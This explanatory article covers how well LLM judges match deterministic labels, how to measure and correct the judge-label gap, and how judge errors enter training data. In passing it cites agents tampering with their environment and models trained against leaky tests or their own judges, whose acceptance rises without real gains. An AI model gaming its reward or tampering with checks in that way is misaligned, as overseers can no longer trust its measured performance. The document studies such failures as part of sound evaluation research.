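# LLM judges against deterministic labels: measuring the gap, and what judge-based acceptance does to training data

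## What does an LLM judge decide, and what are deterministic labels?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of an AI system, often another language model. Developers adopted LLM judges as a cheap replacement for human raters when comparing chatbots. They now also use them in training, where the judge grades a model's attempts at a task and the accepted attempts become training data for that model or a later one. How well this works depends on how often the judge is right. On some tasks, developers can check this by comparing the judge's verdicts with deterministic labels, which are right-or-wrong labels produced by a fixed procedure, such as running a program's tests.

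In the simplest description, an LLM judge is a function that takes a task and an output and returns "accept" or "reject". The deterministic label is a second function that takes the same pair and returns "right" or "wrong". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses one function for the verdict and one for the true label, though its true labels come from people.

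The same judge can return different verdicts on the same output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to set the randomness of the model's sampling to zero. Many judges also return something other than a yes or no. One of the judges tested on web-browsing agents in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives a rating from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success. The judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) answers True or False to each item on a list of criteria. A designer can turn either kind of score into an accept or a reject by setting a threshold.

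### Judging with and without a reference answer

Lambert explains automatic checking with the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose a model answers 78 because it counted 1 as a prime.

A reference-based judge receives the question, the model's answer of 78 and the trusted answer of 77, and only has to notice that the numbers differ. In the prompt from *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is typical, the judge must accept only if the final answer means the same as the reference, and must ignore the reasoning that led to it. A reference-free judge doesn't receive the 77, so it must either do the sum itself or find the error in the model's working. If it also counts 1 as a prime, it gets 78 and accepts the answer.

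*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simple mathematical model of the reference-free judge. In the model, the judge solves the task itself and gets it right with probability c. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the other k − 1 possible answers. It accepts an output whose answer matches its own, so it accepts a share c of the correct answers and a share (1 − c)/(k − 1) of the wrong ones. On four-option multiple choice, a judge that can solve 70% of the questions accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that guesses accepts 25% of both right and wrong answers, so its verdicts carry no information about whether an answer is correct.

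The formula overestimates the judge in cases like the sum of primes, because mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Two language models trained on similar text are apt to reach the same wrong answer, and the judge then accepts more wrong answers than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues allow for this possibility. The formula can also underestimate the judge, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than solving the problem, for instance when the units are plainly wrong. Chen and colleagues leave such tasks out of its scope.

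Giving the judge a reference answer removes the need to solve the task, but it introduces other errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a judge that relies only on references gives low scores to correct answers the references omit. Judges also don't reliably follow a prompt that tells them to compare an answer with the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers swapped the reference for a wrong one, and grading became much less reliable because the judges relied on what they had learned in training instead.

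To grade a longer answer, a judge may need source material rather than a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot. Across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, Kumar and colleagues found that what they showed the judge mattered more than which judge they used.

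### Four kinds of deterministic label

Exact match is the simplest way to produce a deterministic label. A program extracts the final answer from the output and compares it with a stored one. If the stored answer is 77, the program labels 77 "right" and 78 "wrong". Many mathematics prompts include an instruction to put the answer in a box, so that a short pattern search can find it.

Developers usually label code by running unit tests, which execute the program on inputs whose correct results are known. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check it at 0, 1 and 10. The output is labeled "right" only if all three results are correct, though some developers give partial credit.

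A third procedure works for questions about a database. Suppose the task is to write a query that counts the customers who ordered twice last year. The checker runs the model's query and a trusted query on the same database and compares the resulting tables, so the queries themselves don't have to match.

In formal mathematics, the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker tests every step against fixed logical rules, without needing a reference proof for comparison. The field's terminology reflects this difference between checking an answer and matching it to a stored one. Lambert, who helped coin the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", recalls that the first choice was "ground truth rewards". His group dropped it because a test can verify a program even when there is no single correct program to store.

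All four procedures always give the same output the same label, and none of them relies on a model's opinion. This makes them useful for checking a judge, but their labels can still differ from the target property, meaning whatever the designers want from an output. A program that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and nonsense for every other number passes Lambert's Fibonacci tests. An output that reads "seventy-seven" fails a naive comparison with "77". Lù and colleagues mention a web agent that has to make an offer on a particular model of phone. A rule written around one listing would mark the run as a failure if the agent found a different but equally valid one. The judge and the label both approximate the target property, so a disagreement between them does not by itself show which one is wrong.

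Papers on judges also use "gold" or "true" for quite different kinds of labels. Zhang and colleagues' gold labels are majority votes among three stronger language models, while Lù and colleagues' come from six experts who reviewed 1,302 agent runs. Neither kind is deterministic, and a judge's accuracy against one kind of label may not carry over to another.

### Why developers use judges at all

Where a good checker exists, it is normally the better choice, since comparing two strings takes almost no compute. A judge saves money when it replaces human raters. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference judgment at about a dollar or more, and the same judgment from a strong language model at under a cent. Checkers also take work to write. Lù and colleagues observe that each web task needs its own set of rules, which take experts a good deal of time to design.

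A checker can misgrade some outputs, so the grading procedure in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses an LLM judge as a fallback. For search questions, a program first looks for an exact match with a list of accepted answers. If it finds one, the output passes and no judge runs. Otherwise, a judge checks whether the output is a correct answer in different words. The judge can add acceptances but never remove one, so it can correct the matcher's wrong rejections but may also accept some wrong answers.

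Many tasks have no checker. No program can compute whether a poem about a goldfish is good, or whether a reply to a patient covers what it should. Zhang and colleagues study medical and scientific questions without a checker, where the judge's verdicts on the criteria are the only training signal. An agent working for a customer is in a similar position even on tasks with definite answers, because nobody has stored the answers in advance.

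### From acceptance to learning

A verdict can shape what a system learns by four routes.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model attempts many tasks, a filter discards the failures, and developers train a model to imitate what is left. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard method for training agents. In *Marathoner* (2026), unit tests were the only filter, and 40,820 runs on a pool of 53,000 tasks passed. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) combined an answer check with an LLM critic of the reasoning. If a judge is the only filter, every wrong answer it accepts becomes an example for the model to imitate.

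A preference pair is two outputs for the same task, one marked as better, and training teaches the model to favour outputs like the better one. An LLM judge can pick the better output directly, or it can accept or reject answers for the pair. In the data tool *CuratorKIT* (2026), a model rewrites a preferred answer that the judge has rejected, and the rewrite enters the pair if the same judge accepts it. A mistaken verdict can mark the worse output as better, so that training pushes the model away from the right answer.

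Reinforcement learning turns the verdict into a numerical reward, and each update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Zhang and colleagues compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks True. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. The judge keeps grading during training, so it is soon grading outputs from a model that its earlier verdicts have changed.

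Agent memory needs no training. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge labels each finished run a success or a failure without a trusted answer. The system stores a reusable strategy from each success and a warning from each failure, and the agent looks up these notes when it meets similar tasks. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) tests this method with the agent's own model as the judge, which receives the request and the record of the run but no hidden score. Wrong rejections do harm here because the agent is left with a warning against repeating a run that worked. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a single bad entry can contaminate the memory for many later steps.

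### A running example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and the deterministic label marks 300 of them as correct. The base accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct before filtering, is 30%. A judge then grades all 1,000. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct outputs it accepts, is 0.9. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs it accepts, is 0.3. Lee and colleagues use the same two rates in their illustration. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but measured rates vary widely with the judge and the task.

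| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: correct | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Label: wrong | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The 210 wrong outputs that the judge accepts are false positives, and the 30 correct outputs that it rejects are false negatives. The judge accepts 480 outputs in total, an acceptance rate of 48%. Reporting that rate as the model's accuracy would overstate the accuracy by 18 percentage points.

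The precision of the accepted set, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 270 out of 480, or about 56%. Precision is this low because wrong outputs outnumber correct ones by 700 to 300. The judge accepts nine in ten of the correct outputs and only three in ten of the wrong ones, but the accepted set still contains 210 wrong outputs alongside the 270 correct ones.

The filter still raised the share of correct outputs from 30% to 56%. Whether that is enough depends on how the verdicts are used. A developer who fine-tunes on the accepted set trains on 210 wrong answers, which is why Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure of a judge. An agent that uses the same verdicts to write one note per run stores 210 strategies drawn from failures and 30 warnings drawn from successes. Precision does not count the wrong rejections that led to those warnings.

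## How should the gap between judge and labels be specified?

The judge-label gap is the acceptance rate minus the base accuracy, or 18 percentage points in the running example. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same measure to track a judge while a model trains on its verdicts. The gap is easy to compute with labels but harder to interpret, because judges with very different error rates can have the same gap, and a single judge's gap can vary widely across sets of outputs.

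### Where the gap comes from

Let a stand for the base accuracy. Correct outputs make up a share a of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. Wrong outputs make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives

acceptance rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR.

Subtracting a from both sides and collecting the terms gives

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR).

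The first term is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. In the running example these are 21% and 3%, so the gap is 18 points.

The identity holds exactly for any set of outputs on which all three rates have been measured, regardless of which outputs the judge gets wrong. An assumption is needed only when someone applies the TPR and FPR from one set of outputs to another.

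The sign of the gap depends on the base accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel when the base accuracy equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 75% for the judge in the running example. The judge's acceptance rate overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. If 90% of the outputs were correct, this judge would accept 84% of all outputs.

### The ceiling on the gap

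The FPR cannot exceed 1, and the second term can only reduce the gap, so the gap is never larger than 1 − a. A judge could overstate accuracy by up to 95 percentage points for a model that gets 5% of its tasks right, but by at most 10 points for a model that gets 90% right.

Scores can therefore be most misleading on hard tasks. Zhou tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, in an answer format that suppressed its reasoning. The model got 21% right, so the gap could be at most 79 points. After the model trained on its own verdicts, the gap reached 73.5 points. On related problems where the model could reason before answering, it got 84% right before training, and the gap after training was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.

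The bound as given above is true by arithmetic, so it cannot fail, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A test could refute the version that uses the model's accuracy before training, because that version would fail if training made the model sufficiently worse.

"Hard" here means hard for the model that produced the outputs. On the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark, the same model got 64% right when it could reason, and the gap was again only 8.6 points. The gap can also be smaller than the ceiling. When Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B judge its own answers, it accepted 13% of the wrong ones before training. With that FPR, the gap stays below 13 points however hard the task is.

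### A gap of zero can hide many errors

Another judge, with a TPR of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.12, grades the same 1,000 outputs, 300 of which are correct. It accepts 216 of the correct outputs and 84 of the 700 wrong ones. Its acceptance rate and the base accuracy are therefore both 30%, so the gap is zero. But the judge also rejects 84 correct outputs, so 168 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If a developer trained on the accepted outputs, 28% of the training examples would be wrong.

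The cancellation also depends on the base accuracy. Suppose the model improves until 60% of its outputs are correct, and the judge's two rates stay the same. The judge now accepts 432 correct outputs and 48 wrong ones, or 48% of all outputs. The model's accuracy has risen by 30 points, but the reported score has risen by only 18. A developer who checked the gap only at the start would miss this difference.

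### One judge at four base accuracies

The next table shows the judge from the running example, with its TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.3, on four sets of outputs. Only the share of correct outputs changes.

| Base accuracy | Acceptance rate | Gap (points) | Precision | Agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | +28 | 14% | 71% | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 48% | +18 | 56% | 76% | 0.51 | 0.6 |
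| 75% | 75% | 0 | 90% | 85% | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 | 96% | 88% | 0.47 | 0.6 |

Precision changes the most with base accuracy. At a base accuracy of 5%, 1,000 outputs include 50 correct ones, and the judge accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 285 of the 950 wrong ones, so its precision is 45/330, or about 14%. At 90%, it accepts 810 correct outputs and 30 wrong ones, for a precision of about 96%. A judge's precision on easy tasks is therefore a poor estimate of its precision on hard ones.

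High precision may also reflect the model's base accuracy more than the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) subtract the base accuracy from the precision and call the result "verifier gain". In the table, it is 9 points at a base accuracy of 5%, 26 points at 30% and 6 points at 90%. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy improves if a system keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. In their tests of 144 solver-judge pairs, the estimate tracked the real improvement, more closely when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three.

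Agreement, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is the figure papers report most readily, but it can rank a worse judge above a better one. When 90% of the outputs are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, which beats the 88% in the last row of the table. But its TPR and FPR are both 1, so its J is 0, meaning its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

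Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence still. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a training set built that year from agent runs, in which an LLM judge passed 2,871 runs and failed 1,542. To validate the judge, the paper compares it with a second model on 100 runs and reports 91% agreement. This shows that switching to the second model would change the filter's results little, but the precision of the training set remains unknown because a bad run that both judges accept counts as agreement.

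Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach if they kept their acceptance rates but gave verdicts independently, then rescaling so that perfect agreement is 1. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences between chatbot answers on the MT-Bench benchmark. The highest kappa was 0.51, from a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable because the agreement rate excludes pairs that people labeled as ties.

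Kappa gives the accept-everything judge a score of zero, which is correct when a judge is checked against labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports the same result for a human annotator who always chose the more common answer, but attributes it to a known weakness of the measure. The weakness in this setting is that kappa also changes with the base accuracy, from 0.16 to 0.60 in the table for the same judge. When one class is very rare, a few verdicts can determine the score. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), one judge of coding agents had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and −0.01 for tampering with the environment, which agents seldom did.

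J stays at 0.6 in every row because the TPR is computed only on correct outputs and the FPR only on wrong ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two models differ in true accuracy and the judge has the same error rates on both, their acceptance rates differ by the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.6, a real improvement of 10 points raises the acceptance rate by 6 points. The paper recommends reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, which carries the same information as J on a scale from 0 to 1.

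### Which number answers which question

Precision measures how clean a filtered dataset is, and choosing a judge by J can select the wrong one for that purpose. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which break a safety rule. Judge A flags 63 violations and 133 acceptable outputs, for a J of 0.61. Judge B flags 47 violations and 69 acceptable outputs, for a J of 0.49. They prefer A because they want to compare how often different models break the rule.

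Suppose the 83 rare outputs were correct answers and the judges were choosing training data. Judge B's accepted set would be 41% correct and judge A's 32%, but judge A would accept more correct answers, 63 compared with 47. A developer with plenty of outputs to filter might prefer B, while one short of correct examples might prefer A.

For a reward, J is the more useful summary. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the sign of J determines whether training makes wrong outputs rarer or more common. But an average J can hide a problem confined to a few tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a weak set of unit tests whose J was positive overall. Close to half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could predict in advance.

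For a reported score, the gap is the error itself, and a small labeled sample can be enough to correct it.

None of these figures shows which kinds of correct output the judge rejects. Finding out requires a separate TPR and FPR for each stratum, a group of outputs that share a property such as language or difficulty. Suppose that 250 of the 300 correct outputs in the running example are in English and 50 are in Swahili. If the judge accepts 245 of the English outputs and 25 of the Swahili ones, its overall TPR is still 0.9, but its TPR is 0.98 for English and 0.5 for Swahili. Filtering with this judge reduces Swahili's share of the correct training examples from 17% to 9%.

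J does not depend on the share of correct outputs, but it can depend heavily on which model wrote them and on their subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded exam answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In math, its J was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.09 on Gemma's and 0.38 on Qwen's. As a result, the judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen in biology, when Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead.

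Two other studies suggest which strata to look at. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges recognize correct answers more reliably on easy problems and miss more errors when a stronger model made them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted pairs of answers by the type of flaw in the worse one. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer 89.7% of the time overall, but only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was a missing qualification.

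### What a specification should contain

A gap is specific to a judge, a labeling procedure and a set of outputs, so a reader needs to know all three. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) offers 45 questions for documenting a judge, including who its mistakes might harm. Fiedler's shorter checklist for reporting results includes a judge's error rates and J with confidence intervals. Eight items are enough for someone else to recompute the gap.

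The first step is to define the *target property*. Chehbouni and colleagues want developers to do this before they choose a judge, so that the design isn't based only on what the judge can do.

The *label procedure* needs a version number as well as a name. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) ran two open-source math checkers on the same 100 outputs. The first accepted 50 and the second accepted 40, partly because the first did not require a clearly marked final answer. With the same verdicts, any judge would therefore have a gap 10 points larger against the second checker than against the first.

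The *judge* entry should give the exact model version, the sampling settings and the full prompt. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B grade programs under two prompts. With a strict prompt, it accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. About 30% of the programs were correct, so the identity gives a gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of correct programs of −27 points with the first prompt and +63 with the second.

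A judge that returns a rating also needs a *threshold* and a rule for ratings that fall exactly on it. Collot and colleagues advise tuning the threshold on one set of labeled outputs and measuring the judge on another.

*Unparseable verdicts and ties* need a rule because research groups handle them differently. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues count an invalid verdict as half an acceptance. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that allows up to three attempts to get a valid verdict. The rule can noticeably change the measured gap. In one of Zhou's coding experiments, the gap was 27.5 points over parseable verdicts and about 20 points over all candidates.

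The parser can also fail. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which the judge appeared to return 190 verdicts of "correct" and none of "incorrect". The program had searched each verdict for the word "correct", which is also part of "incorrect". The opposite failure, in which every output is rejected, can look like a good result. Ray tested a checker that had an FPR of zero on 80 wrong outputs because it could not parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends counting parse errors separately from rejections.

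The *population* entry records which model produced the outputs, at what stage of its training, and how the researchers sampled them. Stage matters because training on a judge's verdicts changes the outputs the judge receives. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge accepted 65% of the wrong GSM8K answers before such training and 91% afterwards. Sampling matters because many studies use equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A balanced sample is fine for estimating the TPR and FPR, but its precision, agreement and gap are those of a model that is right half the time.

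The *strata* should be fixed before anyone looks at the results, and each rate should be reported with its counts. If a stratum has no correct outputs, its TPR is undefined, and Ray reports such rates as "N/A" instead of zero. The last item to specify is the *date* of the verdicts, because a provider can update a hosted model without notice.

### A specification filled in

Zhou's GSM8K experiment, before any training on the judge's verdicts, shows what the entries look like in practice.

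| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target property | A correct final answer to a grade-school math problem; the quality of the reasoning gets a separate score |
| Label procedure and version | Exact match between the normalized final answer and the dataset's answer; the run's log identifies the dataset files by hash |
| Judge model and prompt | Qwen3-4B, the same model that wrote the answers; a "strict educational grader" prompt with the question, answer and reasoning but no reference answer |
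| Threshold | Accept at a score of 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Unparseable verdicts and ties | Count truncated verdicts as rejections, the rule in Zhou's coding experiments; ties cannot arise, because the judge scores each answer alone |
| Population | Answers from untrained Qwen3-4B to the 1,319 test questions, with reasoning suppressed |
| Strata | Model size and answer format, reported separately |
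| Date | 2026, with downloadable model weights that others can run again |

On these answers the base accuracy was 20.9%, the TPR 0.964 and the FPR 0.651. The identity gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51, which matches the difference between the judge's acceptance rate of 71.6% and the base accuracy. The acceptance rate is more than three times the base accuracy. J is 0.31, so the judge partly separates right answers from wrong ones. It would be a poor filter, though, because it accepts roughly 266 correct answers and 679 wrong ones, a precision of 28%.

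## How can the gap be estimated from a small labelled sample?

When every output has a deterministic label, a developer can compute the gap by subtraction. But often only a few hundred outputs have labels, because the tests are slow to run or someone has to write each reference answer. The outputs with both a judge's verdict and a trusted label form a calibration sample, and a developer can use the judge's errors on that sample to correct its score on the other outputs.

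### Correcting the acceptance rate

Lee and colleagues use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true accuracy = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the medical name for the TPR, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects, or 1 − FPR. The denominator is therefore J.

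The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it accepts 48% of all outputs. The formula gives (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.6, or 30%, which is the true base accuracy. The estimated gap is 48 − 30 = 18 points.

The formula reverses the judge's effect on the score. If every output were wrong, this judge would still accept 30% of them. Each point of real accuracy adds 0.6 points to the acceptance rate. An acceptance rate of 48% is 18 points above 30%, so real accuracy is 18 / 0.6 = 30%.

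### Why the uncertainty grows as J shrinks

Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the measured rates. A 1-point error in the acceptance rate changes the corrected accuracy by 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues use has to cover errors from both samples. Let A be the acceptance rate on n judged outputs, and a the corrected accuracy. The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

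[ A(1 − A)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(wrong outputs in the calibration sample) + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/(correct outputs in the calibration sample) ] / J².

The first term is the sampling error in the judged outputs. The other two come from estimating the FPR and TPR on a small calibration sample. The published interval also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of those two rates, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. The figures below omit this adjustment.

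Suppose the developer has 1,000 judged outputs and labels another 200, chosen at random, of which 60 are correct and 140 wrong. The 95% interval is then 30%, plus or minus 11 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the FPR estimate. Running the judge on a million more outputs would narrow the margin only to about 10 points, because it would not improve the estimates of the judge's error rates.

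With the same samples and a judge whose TPR is 0.6 and FPR is 0.5, the margin would be 76 points, and the interval would cover every possible accuracy.

The margin also depends on how the labels are split between correct and wrong outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining budget. In the running example, their rule assigns about 130 of 200 labels to wrong outputs and gives a margin of 11 points, compared with 12 for an even split. In their simulations of a judge with these error rates, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at each of 21 accuracy levels. The interval around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel.

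A valid interval can still be a poor use of labels. If the developer ignored the judge and reported the accuracy of the 200 labeled outputs, the margin would be about 6 points, little more than half the corrected margin. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when the judge's two error rates are equal, the correction does better than this only if J is above about 0.71, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, was good enough for the correction to do better, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

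### Prediction-powered inference

A different method makes better use of the same data. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes no assumption about how the judge errs. It counts a correct label or an acceptance as 1 and anything else as 0, and estimates

true accuracy = the judge's mean on the large set + the mean of (label − verdict) on the small set.

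In the 200 labeled outputs, the judge rejects 6 of the 60 correct ones and accepts 42 of the 140 wrong ones. The mean difference between label and judge is therefore (6 − 42)/200, or −18 points. Adding this to the judge's 48% acceptance rate gives an estimate of 30% correct. The mean difference is the judge-label gap with its sign reversed, so PPI measures the gap directly instead of deriving it from the TPR and FPR.

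If the verdicts are poor, plain PPI can be less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose a weight for the judge's verdicts. A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the running example is 0.42. The table shows the 95% margins, in percentage points, for 1,000 verdicts and 200 random labels at a base accuracy of 30%.

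| Method | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 (J = 0.6) | TPR 0.6, FPR 0.5 (J = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | ±10.9 | ±76 |
| Labels alone | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| Plain PPI | ±7.0 | ±9.5 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 | ±6.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even plain PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction, for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the sensitivity-specificity correction. For some pairs of models, the interval around the judge's raw score did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits of the data.

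A developer can estimate in advance how many labels the judge will save. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

effective labels = L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)),

where L is the number of labels, N is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the running example ρ² is about 0.30, so 200 labels among 1,200 outputs are worth about 268. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison. His simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. The judge in the running example falls between the two, which is why it reduces the margin by only about a point.

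Results from a judge that agrees strongly with the labels still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, where the judge had a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of significance tests showed a difference between systems that were equally good, compared with an intended rate of 5%. He also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the calibration sample, because the judge will then appear more accurate on that sample than it is elsewhere.

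### When to use which

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs labels for a random sample of the outputs being scored. The sensitivity-specificity correction can use labels from a different set of outputs, even one with a different base accuracy, as long as the judge's true and false positive rates are the same in both sets.

Suppose the labels come from an earlier test in which 60% of the outputs were correct. With the same error rates, the judge accepted 66% of them, a gap of 6 points. Plain PPI would subtract 6 points from the current 48% and report 42%, but the correction would still return 30%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues also found that PPI was biased when the calibration sample's accuracy differed from the test set's, while the correction remained unbiased.

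PPI++ is therefore the better default when a developer can label a fresh random sample from the model under test. The correction suits an older sample, or one built with a chosen mix of right and wrong answers, if there is good reason to think the error rates still apply.

The correction also suits a pass-or-fail decision when the judge's error rates also matter. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a required accuracy into a required acceptance rate. To certify an accuracy above 90%, the judge in the running example would have to accept more than 84% of outputs, plus a margin for the uncertainty in its TPR and FPR. Their test detects a good model less often than PPI does, but they accept this because the estimated TPR and FPR help a developer choose a judge.

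With few labels, the estimated TPR and FPR can be far from their true values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict each rate to a plausible range computed from the labelled data. This can introduce some bias, but it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating the rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

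### Stale calibration

Both methods fail if the judge's error rates have changed since the labels were collected. Suppose the model's accuracy is still 30% and the judge's TPR is still 0.9, but its FPR has risen from 0.3 to 0.5. The judge now accepts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 62% of outputs. The correction, still using the old specificity of 0.7, estimates the accuracy as (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 53%, instead of 30%.

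The model appears to the developer to have improved by 23 points. With the sample sizes used above, the confidence interval runs from about 43% to 64%, but it covers only sampling error, so it does not show that the estimate is wrong. Plain PPI with the old labels would give 44%, which is closer but still wrong.

Fiedler derives a general formula for this error. In terms of TPR and FPR, it is

error = [ a × (change in TPR) + (1 − a) × (change in FPR) ] / (J in the calibration sample),

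where a is the true accuracy. Here that is 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 23 points. The division by J means that a weak judge magnifies even a small change.

A judge's error rates can change a great deal when the model it grades improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a reference-free judge whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as it graded stronger models, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happens because weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easy to spot, while a strong model tends to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A developer who calibrates a judge on a weak model's outputs is therefore likely to underestimate its FPR on a stronger model's outputs.

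Training on the verdicts can also change the rates, as it did in Zhou's GSM8K experiment. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately faulty checker that accepted some numbers near the right answer. Training raised the checker's FPR to nearly 1, and the paper concludes that simple measurements at the start of training are not enough to evaluate a checker.

Rerunning the judge on the old calibration outputs shows whether the judge itself has changed, for example after a provider's update. It can't show whether the model now makes mistakes the judge is worse at catching, because the old outputs don't contain those mistakes. To check for them, the developer needs new labels on current outputs.

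Those labels also have to come from outside the judge. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), researchers trained an image model in five rounds against a judge that they updated only between rounds, using new images it had labeled itself. The judge's correlation with an outside panel recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

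### One calibration sample for several models

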